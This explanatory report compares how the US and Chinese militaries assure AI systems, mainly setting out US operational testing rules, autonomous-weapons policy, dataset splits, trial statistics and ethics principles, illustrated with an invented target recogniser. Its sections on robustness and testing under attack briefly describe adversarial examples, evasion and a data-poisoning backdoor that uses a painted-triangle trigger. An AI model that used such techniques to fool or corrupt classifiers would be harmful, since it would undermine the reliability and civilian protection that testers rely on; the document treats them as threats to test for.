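# How the Chinese and US militaries assure their AI systems: a comparison

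## What does assurance of a military AI system mean?

Assurance means gathering evidence that justifies confidence that a system will do what it should, within known limits and risks. Engineers have done this for aircraft and machinery for decades. Armed forces now have to do it for artificial intelligence (AI) too, such as software that picks out vehicles in drone footage, steers an uncrewed boat or proposes a course of action to a staff officer. The US Department of Defense (DoD), which has also used the name Department of War since 2025, and China's People's Liberation Army (PLA), the armed forces of the Chinese Communist Party, both want such systems and need a way to tell which ones commanders should trust.

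The PLA calls building AI into its forces intelligentization (智能化). In *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026) describe it as a top priority of Xi Jinping, who leads both the Party and the commission that commands the PLA, and connect it with the goal of matching or exceeding US military capabilities by mid-century. They explain three steps, in which mechanization supplies modern weapons in quantity, informatization draws digital data from those weapons and connects them, and finally intelligentization applies AI to the resulting mass of data to automate weapons and speed up decisions. The term is otherwise vague. Bresnick (2024) notes in *China's Military AI Roadblocks* that the PLA has released no official guidance on its concepts for intelligentized warfare, and considers the vagueness deliberate.

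### Why learned software resists the usual checks

A hand-written program consists of rules that a tester can read. The tester can trace which input leads to which result and find the faulty line when something goes wrong. A machine-learning model has no such lines, because its developers feed it examples, such as photographs labelled "tank" or "bus", and a training procedure adjusts many numerical settings until the model's answers match the labels. *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), the US Department of Defense's rulebook for operational testing of AI, draws the same contrast and warns that repeated training on the same data can yield different models.

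Testers cannot try every input to an AI system. Even a greyscale picture of 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 shades per pixel, has 256 to the power of 10,000 possible versions. So testers take a sample, which is a fair guide only to inputs that resemble it. Kapusta, Jin and colleagues (2025), most of them staff of the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office, add in *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* that a thorough test can need more data than anyone could feasibly collect. Small changes to an input may produce chaotic changes in the output, and there is usually no formal theory to guarantee the model's behaviour. The model can also drift after fielding, because its owners retrain it or because conditions no longer match the training data.

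That last problem is close to unavoidable. *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), a National Academies study for the US Department of the Air Force (DAF), says that fielded models will certainly meet conditions absent from their training data and behave in unanticipated ways. Engineers often compensate for an unreliable part by fitting two. If the two parts fail independently, each once in a thousand cases, both fail together only once in a million. The study, drawing on a presentation by the vehicle-safety team at the chip-maker NVIDIA, explains that this does not hold for two neural networks, because both may fail for the same reason (neither was trained on data with fog, say) and no known technique can analyse such shared failures. One remedy is to pair a network with rule-based software and let a separate module choose between their answers.

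Robustness is how well performance holds up when inputs differ from the training data or when somebody manipulates them. Snow or dust may happen to expose a model's weak points, but an enemy deliberately looks for them. An adversarial example is an input altered on purpose to make a machine-learning model err. Kapusta and colleagues give the case of subtle pixel changes that fool an image classifier. Translations from Chinese often use the term "adversarial sample" instead. A good average score on ordinary images is a poor guide to robustness to such attacks, because the attacker picks the rare input on which the model fails.

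### Testing, and the argument built on it

Test and evaluation (in Chinese 试验鉴定) means measuring a system's performance and judging whether it meets its purpose. American practice divides it into two types. Developmental testing checks a system against its technical specifications and contract while engineers are still building it. Operational testing checks it with typical users in conditions as close to combat as the testers can manage. The US Air Force has long kept the two separate for aircraft. A design that fails its operational test goes back to developmental testing, and one that passes goes to the squadrons.

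The National Academies committee concluded that this sequence fails for AI because a model needs monitoring, retraining and fresh tests throughout its service, and the units that receive it lack the equipment and trained people to do this. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), a think tank in Washington, also cautions that technical measures of a module's performance may not correlate directly with its performance in operations.

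Assurance is wider than testing. Kapusta and colleagues define it as grounds for sufficient confidence that an AI system, within its defined scope, will achieve its intended outcomes without unacceptable risks throughout its life. They want developers to state this as a claim and support it with an assurance case, a structured argument backed by evidence. For a system that recognises targets, the case might contain test results, a history of the training images, a cybersecurity report, and a rule against using the system at night because nobody has tested it then. The National Academies committee and David Tate, of the Institute for Defense Analyses, both say that testing produces the evidence that completes the argument. Tate defines a trustworthy system as one that dependably does its job, dependably avoids doing undesirable things, and is dependably used correctly by the humans who work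 with it.

### 可信 and 安全

Chinese authors discuss much of this under the label 可信人工智能, or "trustworthy AI". 可信 means roughly "can be believed" or "can be relied on". The label usually covers AI that is explainable, controllable, reliable, robust and predictable. Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) convened a working group on such terms that included two professors from the PLA's National University of Defense Technology. The group's glossary, *人工智能术语研究阶段性成果* (2024), defines reliability as performing the intended function consistently under varied conditions, with some ability to resist malicious attack and a fallback for serious trouble. Controllability means that people can supervise, interrupt or end what the system does, and that a human remains ultimately responsible.

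These definitions come from scholars and do not bind PLA units. They show that 可信 can mean that a machine keeps working under attack or that people can stop it, so an article with 可信 in its title could be about either.

安全 (anquan) is harder to translate. The Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* explains that in English, "safety" is for things that may be faulty in themselves, as in aviation, and "security" is for protection against an attacker. Chinese uses one word for both, so translators have to choose, and their choices sometimes vary even within one document. The English text of TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework*, a civilian document from China's cybersecurity standards committee, has "safety" in its title and "security" in its first principle. DigiChina's *Artificial Intelligence Security White Paper* (2019), a translation of a Chinese think tank's paper,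 has "security" in its title, but its discussion of public fears starts from Asimov's laws of robotics, which most English speakers would consider a safety topic.

The Chinese word 安全 can mean either "safety" or "security". If a Chinese engineer writes that designers must raise the 安全 of intelligent weapons, translating it as "safety" suggests a concern about accidents, while "security" suggests a concern about hackers. Over a hundred articles, a translator's habit of choosing one word could create a false difference between the two militaries or hide a real one. The right translation depends on whether the passage describes a malfunction or an intruder.

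The English habit of separating safety from security also has a drawback. Kapusta and colleagues imagine a robot that passes every separate review. The penetration testers look for familiar software vulnerabilities, and the safety board checks the mechanical parts. Nobody notices that a manipulated sensor input could make the robot move dangerously, which is both a security and a safety problem.

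### Four purposes

Everything in the definition of assurance turns on which risks count as unacceptable. Kapusta and colleagues define harm very broadly, as undesirable impact on individuals, property, the environment, society or mission outcomes. On that definition a missed tank and a dead bus driver are both harms. That suits a general framework, but a comparison of two militaries needs to know which harm the testers have in mind, and so it helps to separate four purposes that assurance can serve:

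- Combat reliability is whether a system performs its military task under battlefield conditions, including enemy interference.
- System safety means avoiding unintended harm from a system's accidents, mistakes or misuse, such as a drone that falls on its own launch crew.
- Civilian protection means avoiding unlawful or excessive harm to people who are not legitimate targets.
- Strategic risk is the danger that AI failures start or escalate a war, or that commanders lose control of AI-enabled forces. CNAS, in *U.S.-China Competition and Military AI* (2023), defines the term by its results alone, as increased risks of armed conflict or the threat of nuclear war.

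Two purposes of assurance, system safety and civilian protection, overlap. A system that mistakes a bus for a troop carrier fails on both. But a weapon can work exactly as its designers intended and still kill civilians if its commander picks an unlawful target.

### An invented target recogniser

A hypothetical recogniser scans images of vehicles and raises an alert for each one it classes as military. It detects 95% of military vehicles and wrongly flags 2% of civilian ones. On a road with 100 military and 2,000 civilian vehicles, it raises 95 correct alerts and 40 wrong ones, so about 70% of its 135 alerts are correct. Testers call the 95% figure recall and the 70% figure precision.

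Precision depends on the traffic as well as on the recogniser. With M military and C civilian vehicles, a detection rate d and a false-alarm rate f, it equals dM / (dM + fC). The same software can therefore look excellent in one place and poor in another:

| Invented setting | Correct alerts | Wrong alerts | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 military, 100 civilian vehicles | 95 | 2 | 98% |
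| 100 military, 2,000 civilian | 95 | 40 | 70% |
| 100 military, 10,000 civilian | 95 | 200 | 32% |
| No military, 2,000 civilian | 0 | 40 | 0% |
| 100 disguised military (40% detected), 2,000 civilian | 40 | 40 | 50% |

Accuracy, the share of all vehicles that the recogniser classifies correctly, is the measure that makes it look best. On the road with 2,000 civilian vehicles, its accuracy is 97.9%, but a device that never raised an alert would score 95.2%.

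The recogniser looks good for combat reliability because it misses only five in a hundred enemy vehicles. It looks less good to a commander who is short of missiles, because if every alert draws one missile, 40 of 135 are wasted. That commander and the civilians on the road both want fewer false alarms. A commander with plenty of cheap munitions may prefer a less strict recogniser that finds 99 of the military vehicles and flags 6% of the civilian ones. Whether catching four more enemy vehicles is worth flagging 80 more civilian ones depends on the recogniser's purpose.

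How many of the 40 civilian vehicles are harmed depends on the checks between an alert and a strike. If a person reviews each alert and rejects 30 of the wrong ones, ten remain. The recogniser's scores are the same with or without that review, so testing the software alone cannot show how well civilians are protected. The scores are also of little use for judging system safety, because the 95 correct alerts may include the unit's own trucks, which are correctly labelled "military" but would be disastrous to strike.

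The row with no military vehicles illustrates strategic risk. On a quiet border, all 40 alerts are false. If those alerts feed a system that warns of an attack, an error rate that a battalion in combat could tolerate might help start a crisis.

With the military vehicles disguised, half of the alerts are wrong, but the number of civilian vehicles flagged is still 40. Hardening the recogniser against this kind of disguise makes it much more reliable in combat but does not directly protect civilians. Hardening it against tricks that make civilian vehicles look military would improve reliability and protect civilians. A paper about robustness is therefore evidence of concern for civilians only if it addresses the risk of mistaking civilian vehicles for military ones.

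### What each side lets outsiders see

The DoD publishes its testing rules, including its manuals and, for the earlier stage of testing, its *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025). Outsiders can sometimes question the testers. Air Force test leaders briefed the National Academies committee, which concluded in 2023 that the service had no standard, repeatable process for testing and fielding AI. Such findings are a useful check on the manuals, which set requirements but are a poor guide to whether programmes met them. The openness has limits. For example, the paper by Kapusta and colleagues went through an official security review before publication.

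Outsiders studying how the PLA assures its AI systems rely mostly on journal articles, procurement notices and a few published standards. PLA affiliates wrote 20 of the 59 articles that Bresnick studied most closely. The other authors probably know less about sensitive systems, and even the affiliates may not know the latest work or have permission to discuss it. Openly criticizing the PLA can damage a career, so Bresnick treated recommendations for improvement as hints of present weakness. That reading is sensible but still an inference. Wang and colleagues warn that journal findings may not represent what units do.

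Procurement notices are closer to practice. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines thousands of requests for proposals that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. A request is good evidence that someone in the PLA wanted something, but it doesn't show whether a supplier delivered it or anyone tested it.

Wang and colleagues found little discussion of escalation in more than 100 articles from 2024 and 2025, but it is hard to know how to interpret this. Bresnick, reading articles from 2020 to 2022, found that most of the scholars cited in the study worried about strategic stability. Opinion may have shifted in between, or censorship may have become stricter. Part of the difference may also come from how they selected articles. Bresnick searched for articles that paired AI with words such as "deterrence", "strategic stability" and "weapon", which was bound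 to turn up people who write about escalation, while Wang and colleagues drew theirs from 16 journals with PLA affiliations.

An omission is more informative when a document would be expected to cover the subject. If a PLA standard listed every criterion a weapon must meet and left out harm to civilians, that would be informative about the standard, though other PLA rules might still cover such harm. The absence of civilians from a paper on image compression is not evidence of anything. American texts need the same care, since a test manual may omit escalation only because another office handles it.

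## How does the US Department of Defense test AI-enabled systems?

American operational testers work from a list of things they must measure, so it is fairly easy to check what the list leaves out. For AI, the list is in Department of Defense (DoD) Manual 5000.101, issued by the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) and in force since 9 December 2024. The armed services run the tests, and DOT&E approves the plans for the largest programmes and for others on its oversight list. The manual's parent rule, *DoD Instruction 5000.98* (2024), took effect the same day and governs operational testing of military equipment in general.

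DoD instructions and manuals set out what testers must do, and guidebooks explain how to do it, according to webinar slides from CSIAC (2025), a DoD information centre. In February 2025, the DoD published a guidebook on AI-enabled systems for developmental testing, the earlier stage of testing. A companion guidebook on autonomous systems, finished in September (Department of Defense, 2025), has a policy chapter that explains the rules on autonomous weapons and on checking simulations. Engineers can use both guidebooks while a design is still cheap to change, but unlike the manual, neither is binding.

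According to the manual, the one purpose of operational testing is to evaluate "operational effectiveness, suitability, survivability, and lethality (as applicable)". These are long-standing terms in military testing. A reconnaissance drone is effective if an ordinary crew can use it to find what they were sent to find, suitable if the unit can keep it flying with its existing mechanics and training, and survivable if it gets through jamming and gunfire. Lethality is a weapon's effect on its target. All four are mostly about combat reliability, although the DoD has traditionally counted safety in use as part of suitability.

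A large part of current AI falls outside the manual, which concentrates on supervised learning (training on labelled examples). The manual does not apply to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards, or to generative AI, which includes chatbots. DOT&E promised an update once test procedures for these methods mature, but in March 2026 its page *DoDI 5000.98 and DoDM Information* still listed the AI manual without mentioning a successor. Test plans must nevertheless already allow for "hallucinations", a fault of generative models that the glossary defines as generated content that is nonsensical or unfaithful to its source.

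The DoD is under orders to adopt more of the AI that the manual excludes. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, directs national security agencies to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff without delay. If a command buys a chatbot to draft battle plans, Instruction 5000.98 still applies, but the manual's AI procedures do not. The memorandum also gave the DoD and the intelligence agencies until 3 October 2026 to submit standard methods for testing AI. They are to write these at "appropriate classification levels", so outsiders may see only some of them.

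### Four sets of data

Most of the manual's procedures start from data, because a learned model is only as good a guide to the battlefield as the examples behind it. The manual separates four datasets:

| Dataset | Purpose | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Developers teach the model with it | Nobody may use it to judge operational performance |
| Validation | Developers check how learning is going and tune settings | Comes from the same population as the training data |
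| Test | Shows what the finished model can and cannot do | Developers and testers share it |
| Independent test | Shows how the model copes with realistic and unfamiliar conditions | Testers withhold it from developers |

The invented target recogniser from the previous section shows why the last row matters. Suppose its developer photographs vehicles on one desert range in summer and divides the pictures at random into training, validation and test sets. The model could score very well on the test pictures by learning something peculiar to that range, such as that tanks there always stand on churned sand. The test pictures would not reveal this, because they share the same peculiarity. The independent set should expose it, because testers build that set around existing planning scenarios for real operations and include conditions that the training data lack, such as snow or a burning village.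 They also allow for spurious or erroneous inputs, such as blank frames from a broken camera.

The independent set must have "no common instance" with the other three, but it can still contain data very similar to theirs. Two video frames taken a second apart are different instances, yet a model trained on one will handle the other easily. The requirement for unfamiliar conditions reduces this problem, and a careful tester would also avoid splitting data from one flight or location between the independent set and the others. The hidden data also becomes less secret with use, because developers learn something about it each time they receive a score. The manual's guidance that the independent set should grow over time partly addresses this.

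Testers also have to decide how much data is enough. The manual suggests measuring how far the test data differ from the training data, and whether they contain the combinations of features that crews will meet in the field. If the recogniser must cope with ten vehicle types, four kinds of terrain, four seasons, four kinds of weather and three times of day, there are 1,920 combinations. Software testers often settle for covering every pair of features, such as "fuel truck" with "snow", which here takes only 40 well-chosen pictures. But those pictures could miss a failure that occurs only with a combination of three features, such as fuel trucks in snow at dusk. One picture per pair is also too few to estimate how often the model fails.

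### From the model to the crew

The manual makes testing the model by itself optional and lists what such tests "may include". They can cover accuracy, precision and recall, and how much the results vary when developers retrain the model on the same data. If one training run produces a recogniser that finds 95% of the tanks and the next produces one that finds 88%, the submitted version's score was partly luck.

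Testers must evaluate the model inside the complete system. A model developed on a rack of servers may have to run on a drone's small processor. Engineers then shrink it, usually by storing its numbers less precisely, and the smaller version can give different answers. Testers must also look for emergent behaviour, meaning unexpected behaviour that arises when components interact, and evaluate the consequences of errors. Some situations are too dangerous or too rare to stage, so testers combine real equipment with people in simulators and wholly simulated forces.

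The complete system includes the people who use it. The manual requires testers to measure how often the human and the machine together do the assigned task correctly, how often the system does something nobody asked for, and how quickly it responds. Testers also assess whether users can predict what the system will do, including outside the conditions it was built for, and notice odd behaviour early enough to stop it. A reviewer will catch more or fewer of the recogniser's false alerts depending on the screen, the time available and how tired the reviewer is.

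### Testing under attack

Live-fire testing grew out of shooting real munitions at real vehicles to see what broke. For AI-enabled systems, the manual extends it to attacks on the model, which must include data poisoning, evasion, interrogation and extraction. An enemy who poisoned an image recogniser's training data might add pictures of military trucks with a small white triangle on the door, all labelled "civilian", and later paint white triangles on its own trucks. Evasion, which includes disguises and adversarial examples, needs no access to the training data. Interrogation means querying the system repeatedly to find out how it responds. Security specialists generally use "extraction" to mean stealing a model or its training data, but the manual's glossary defines it more loosely as using AI techniques to retrieve information from data.

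The manual puts these attacks under survivability and lethality, so testers treat them mainly as threats to the mission. Its definition of evasion is broad enough to include an enemy making ambulances look like missile launchers to provoke an atrocity, but the manual does not require testers to test for this. A programme could therefore pass the attack tests by showing only that camouflage does not hide enemy tanks.

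### After fielding

The National Academies committee wanted testing to continue throughout a model's service, and on paper the DoD has adopted the idea. Under the manual, a programme manager must decide in advance what will trigger new tests after fielding and plan how to keep the data up to date as missions change. Testers must help detect data drift, and they support safeguards such as automatic alerts and the ability to return to an earlier version of the model or a safer mode.

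There is some evidence that practice lags behind policy. For a report of 14 October 2026, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed officials on ten of the Pentagon's AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that three of the ten officials did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment. Six said their teams had identified risks in operational use. Some of the projects were at an early stage, which may excuse uncertainty about monitoring, and ten projects out of more than 300 are too few to show how common the problem is. Still, a programme that plans monitoring late may find that its contract gives it no access to the data it needs.

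### Safety and ethics

Under the manual, system safety and ethics "inform" the verdict on effectiveness and suitability. Testers must evaluate systems against the DoD's five AI ethical principles of 2020, which the next section covers. They must also evaluate system safety, for example by looking at how well a system minimises AI accidents, mistakes or misuse that could cause "unnecessary harm to users, equipment, or other systems". Every programme's test strategy must include a plan for assessing the safety of the functions that AI performs.

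That definition names the soldiers who use the system and the DoD's property, but not civilians. The list is only an example, so a tester could still count a civilian death as a mistake that matters for suitability. But the text's risk assessment, which decides how much testing a system needs, does not name civilians either. It covers risks to the user, the test objectives, the acquisition programme, the mission and DoD operations, so a civilian death would count only indirectly, if it damaged the mission.

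Operational test plans address harm to civilians through a separate rule on autonomy in weapons. The plans must satisfy this rule where applicable, and it defines failure in terms of who is hit.

### Weapons that choose their own targets

The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09* (2023), first issued in 2012, covers weapons with autonomous and semi-autonomous functions. An autonomous weapon, such as a drone that circles over an area and dives on any radar it detects, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator once activated. A semi-autonomous weapon, such as a missile that homes in on the ship its operator chose, engages only the individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected.

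The directive aims to reduce the probability and consequences of failures that could lead to an "unintended engagement". It defines this as force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target, including collateral damage beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. Destroying a bus because the software mistook it for a troop carrier would count, as would a strike on friendly troops, but civilian deaths that a commander foresaw and lawfully accepted would not. Minimising failure means reducing the risk to acceptable levels "while meeting mission objectives", so the directive does not require avoiding all risk by never firing.

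Autonomous weapons outside certain exempt categories need approval from senior officials twice, before formal development and before fielding. The Under Secretary for Policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering joins them for the first, and the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment for the second. In the first review, they check that the design lets people exercise appropriate judgment over the use of force and accounts for risks to non-targets. They also check that the weapon is designed to finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended, or else to stop or ask for instructions. In the second, they look at results from tests under realistic conditions, including possible enemy action. Tests must have shown that engineers can reprogram the system fast enough to correct unintended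 behaviour, and a legal review must be complete.

Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this review, as are supervised systems that defend bases, vehicles or ships against incoming missiles and other objects. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the review in cases of urgent military need, but the waiver covers only the approvals. The directive still requires realistic developmental and operational testing of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, whatever route a programme takes through the acquisition system. The directive does not apply to cyber weapons, mines or unarmed vehicles.

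The directive does not ban autonomous weapons or require a human to approve each shot, though many readers think it does one or the other. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, made this point about the 2012 version, and it also holds for the 2023 text. Human Rights Watch (2023) welcomed the existence of a process for developing and testing such weapons but considered the new directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks.

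Whether a weapon needs senior review depends on how the DoD intends to use it, so the same hardware may need review for one use but not another. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, an article in the law and policy journal Just Security, gives the example of the Altius drone, made by the defence company Anduril. The drone can reportedly carry out a whole mission by itself, but Anduril says an operator makes the final decision to strike, which makes it semi-autonomous in use. The article also imagines a brigade sending a swarm against a particular formation of tanks, which scatters before the swarm arrives. If the swarm then hunts for single tanks in the area, it is unclear whether it is still attacking the group that a human selected. Testers need an answer because a swarm searching for single tanks has a very different chance of hitting a civilian vehicle,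 such as a tractor, than one attacking a fixed formation.

Neither the manual nor the directive mentions escalation. The directive would count a mistaken shot across a quiet border as an unintended engagement, but testers have no instruction to consider whether the shot could start a conflict. Senior reviewers could raise the issue, since they include the DoD's policy chief.

The directive may soon change. The White House memorandum NSPM-11 ordered the DoD to update it within 90 days, by 3 September 2026, and to review it every year. Just Security described the update as pending in July. It is unclear whether the DoD met the deadline, so the 2023 version remains the latest one known. The memorandum gives some idea of how the directive might change. It requires AI for national security to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and defines these words in terms of performance and command.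 Reliability, for instance, is the ability to perform as required, without failure, under given conditions. Its assurance provisions also require that no company be able to disable or degrade an AI system on which troops depend. The memorandum's opening mentions precise operations that minimise harm to civilians, but none of the four definitions refers to them.

### How much testing is enough?

The directive calls for "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will work as expected but sets no numerical threshold. Verifying that a system meets such a threshold could take many trials. If a system fails in a fraction p of its uses and trials are independent, the chance that it completes n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. A system with a 1% failure rate would complete 100 trials without a failure 37% of the time, so such a result is weak evidence that the true rate is below 1%.

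Testers who want 95% confidence that the rate is below 1% need a longer run, long enough that a system with a 1% rate would get through it by luck no more than 5% of the time. That means 0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, or n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1. They need 299 trials and no failures. The number rises quickly as the demand gets stricter:

| Claim at 95% confidence | Failure-free trials needed |
|---|---|
| Fails in under 10% of uses | 29 |
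| Under 1% | 299 |
| Under 0.1% | 2,995 |
| Under 0.01% | 29,956 |

If one trial fails, supporting the claim that a system fails in less than 1% of uses takes 473 trials instead of 299. Even a system that fails in 0.5% of uses, half the limit, has a 22% chance of completing 299 trials without a failure. A programme that wants a fair chance of passing must therefore build a system that fails far less often than the limit or run a larger test that allows a few failures.

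These results hold only for the conditions in which the trials took place. If 269 of the 299 trials were by day and 30 by night, the night trials on their own support only the claim that the system fails in less than about 9.5% of uses at night. The reasoning also assumes that later uses will resemble the trials, but an enemy will try to make them different. Retraining is another problem, because the trials tested the earlier model. Engineers may have good reasons to think that the new model behaves similarly, but they have to argue for it.

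Simulation makes it practical to run thousands of trials, but these trials establish only the failure rate in the simulator. The manual therefore requires a check that the simulator represents the real world well enough, and it instructs testers to concentrate on how faithfully the simulation represents the system's performance and surroundings.

An assurance case can set out such counts together with their conditions. The manual leaves guidance and best practices for testing AI to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office, some of whose staff recommended such cases in April 2025. For the invented recogniser, a short one might read:

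- **Claim.** On the region's roads by day, crews will approve a strike on fewer than 1% of the civilian vehicles that the recogniser wrongly flags.
- **Evidence.** Ordinary crews reviewed 299 false alerts, mixed in with correct ones, and rejected every one. The pictures came from the independent dataset.
- **Link between the two.** The pictures are a random sample of daytime traffic in the region. The crews had the same screens and the same few seconds per alert that they will have in service, and the software was the compressed version that the drone carries.
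- **Limits.** Nobody tested the system at night, in snow, or against civilian vehicles that an enemy had altered to look military. Commanders may not use it in those conditions.
- **Expiry.** The claim lapses when engineers retrain the model or the traffic changes noticeably, until testers repeat the trials.

Even this small case requires a lot of test data. The recogniser wrongly flags 2% of civilian vehicles, so testers need pictures of about 15,000 of them to collect 299 false alerts. The resulting figure is useful to lawyers as well as commanders. If the 2% rate is right and crews approve fewer than 1% of the false alerts, fewer than one in 5,000 passing civilian vehicles ends up as an approved target.

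Writing the argument out this way lets a sceptic object to specific steps, and the step from trial results to performance in combat is the most open to challenge. Crews in a trial may be better rested than crews in their third week of fighting, and they may suspect that the testers have planted false alerts. Mistakes by the same reviewer are also not independent, so 299 alerts shown to one excellent sergeant are much weaker evidence than 299 shown to many different crews.

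### Who does the testing

The DoD now has fewer people in the offices that check the work of others. In a May 2025 memorandum, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut DOT&E to 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior leader. Directive 3000.09 alone makes the office responsible for overseeing realistic test standards for autonomous weapons, judging whether the programmes it oversees have met them, and setting standards for collecting data after fielding. The office is also responsible for the promised update on generative AI and reinforcement learning. With so few staff, it can still approve plans but will probably have less time to question them.

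According to a GAO finding reported by KJZZ, the group that manages education on the Pentagon's responsible-AI guidelines had authority to hire ten people in 2023 but had filled only three of the posts by February 2026, with little prospect of filling the rest. Officials told the GAO that better access to expertise in responsible AI would help them.

The Center for Calibrated Trust Measurement and Evaluation, which is outside the test offices at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, is researching for the DoD how to measure whether operators trust a system as much as its performance justifies. On the road where 70% of the recogniser's alerts are correct, a crew that approves every alert trusts it too much, while a crew that has stopped looking at the alerts trusts it too little and loses 95 correct detections. Operational testers need such measures because the manual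 requires them to assess confidence between user and machine.

Some outside criticism concerns rules that slow testing. CNAS recommended in March 2025 that the DoD adapt its test safety policies to AI-enabled and autonomous systems, since a failure in an uncrewed vehicle poses a different risk to human life from a failure in a crewed one. Such a change could make a run of 299 trials much more practical. NSPM-11 calls for a plan that includes an AI test range, subject to funding.

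The DoD's leaders are more interested in speed. The department announced in January 2026 that it would become an "AI-first" force, and in September Hegseth set up Project Agincourt to prepare a new command for autonomous warfare by October 2027. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare* quotes a letter of 19 October from the project's leaders, Owen West and Max Strasiser: "Competitions, exercises and combat performance will determine which systems scale, and which are cut." They add that nobody will declare the new systems ready on paper. The letter does not specify when operational testing will begin.

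Combat is a realistic test and would quickly expose a drone that cannot cope with jamming, but it is a poor way to find rare mistakes. If a unit fires 50 drones and none malfunctions, it can conclude with 95% confidence only that the malfunction rate is below about 6%. During a battle, there is also often nobody to establish whether a destroyed truck was military. Competitions have a similar bias, because the entrants who hit the most targets win, unless the organisers put civilian traffic on the range and deduct points for hitting it.

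Congress might also change who judges the results. The National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee's defence bill for fiscal year 2027 would create a command for robotic and autonomous systems with its own budget line and operational test authority. The provision is only in the Senate's version. If it became law, the command that wants the weapons would also run the tests used to decide whether they are ready, much as the services do now. The outside check would depend on DOT&E.

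## What place do ethics and law have in US assurance?

Manual 5000.101 requires operational testers to evaluate AI systems against five ethical principles, which the DoD adopted in February 2020. The Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside advisers, spent 15 months drafting them. They apply in and out of combat, according to the Department of Defense's *DOD Adopts 5 Principles of Artificial Intelligence Ethics*. The official wording contains no metrics, but a tester of the invented target recogniser could find something to measure under each principle:

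| Principle | What the DoD commits to | What a tester could measure | Main purposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible | People use appropriate judgment and care, and remain responsible for the system | How often crews approve wrong alerts, and whether logs show who approved each one | Civilian protection, system safety |
| Equitable | Deliberate steps to minimise unintended bias | Error rates for each type of vehicle, region or group of people | Civilian protection, combat reliability |
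| Traceable | Staff understand the technology, and others can audit its data, design and documents | Whether an outside team can reproduce a test score from the records | All four, indirectly |
| Reliable | Well-defined uses, with testing of safety, security and effectiveness throughout the system's life | Failure rates in each defined use, measured again after retraining | Combat reliability, system safety |
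| Governable | The ability to detect and avoid unintended consequences, and to switch the system off | The share of stop orders that work, and how long they take | System safety, strategic risk |

Bias matters in targeting as well as in hiring software. Suppose the 2,000 civilian vehicles on the recogniser's road are 1,800 cars and 200 minibuses, and it wrongly flags 1% of the cars and 11% of the minibuses. That is 18 cars and 22 minibuses, so the overall false-alarm rate is still 2%. Minibuses are a tenth of the traffic but receive more than half of the false alarms, which a tester who reports only the overall rate would miss.

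Testers could check whether a drone is governable by ordering it to break off its attack many times. If it stops 59 times out of 59, they can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of such orders fail. They should also measure how long it takes to respond, because a drone flying at 30 metres per second covers 120 metres in a four-second delay. They should then repeat the trial with the radio link jammed, when no order can arrive. Governability is the principle most relevant to strategic risk, because a commander on a quiet border may have only seconds to call off a mistaken attack.

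Responsibility is harder to test. Logs can show who approved a strike, but they can't show that anybody will answer for a mistake.

The five principles contain no reference to civilians, the law of war or escalation. Several of the principles benefit civilians indirectly, and DoD lawyers review weapons separately.

### From principles to programmes

In May 2021, Deputy Secretary of Defense Kathleen Hicks set six tenets for putting the principles into practice, an effort called Responsible AI. *Pentagon Launches Strategy for Responsible AI Implementation* (Edwards, 2022) lists them as governance, warfighter trust, the product and acquisition lifecycle, requirements validation, a responsible AI ecosystem and the workforce. The Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway followed in June 2022, with 64 lines of effort for offices across the DoD. The DoD also expected Responsible AI to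 speed up adoption by overcoming hesitancy, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, the October 2026 report that KJZZ covered.

The Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO), which leads this work, released a Responsible AI Toolkit in November 2023. Project teams use this voluntary self-assessment from early design to monitoring in service, recording risks and how they plan to address them. It helps teams remember awkward questions, but the team that built the system also writes the answers, so a completed assessment is weaker evidence than an independent test.

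By April 2026, 29 of the 64 efforts were still incomplete, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026). The council that coordinates the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and it still had no charter. In GAO's survey of ten AI projects, four officials said that their projects' requirements did not align with the tenets, KJZZ reports. This matters for assurance because developmental testers check a system against its requirements, so they can't fail it for its error rate on minibuses unless a requirement sets an acceptable one.

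Alissa Czyz, who directed GAO's review, pointed out that the tenets are in a memo, not a department instruction. Much of the weakness in Responsible AI therefore predates the January 2026 strategy, and some of it goes back to the previous administration.

### The January 2026 strategy

The Department of War's (2026) memorandum of 9 January has a short section on responsible AI, subtitled "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". In it, Hegseth says that diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) and "social ideology" have no place in the department. He bars AI models with ideological "tuning" that interferes with objectively truthful answers, and he requires models to be free of usage policies that might limit lawful military applications.

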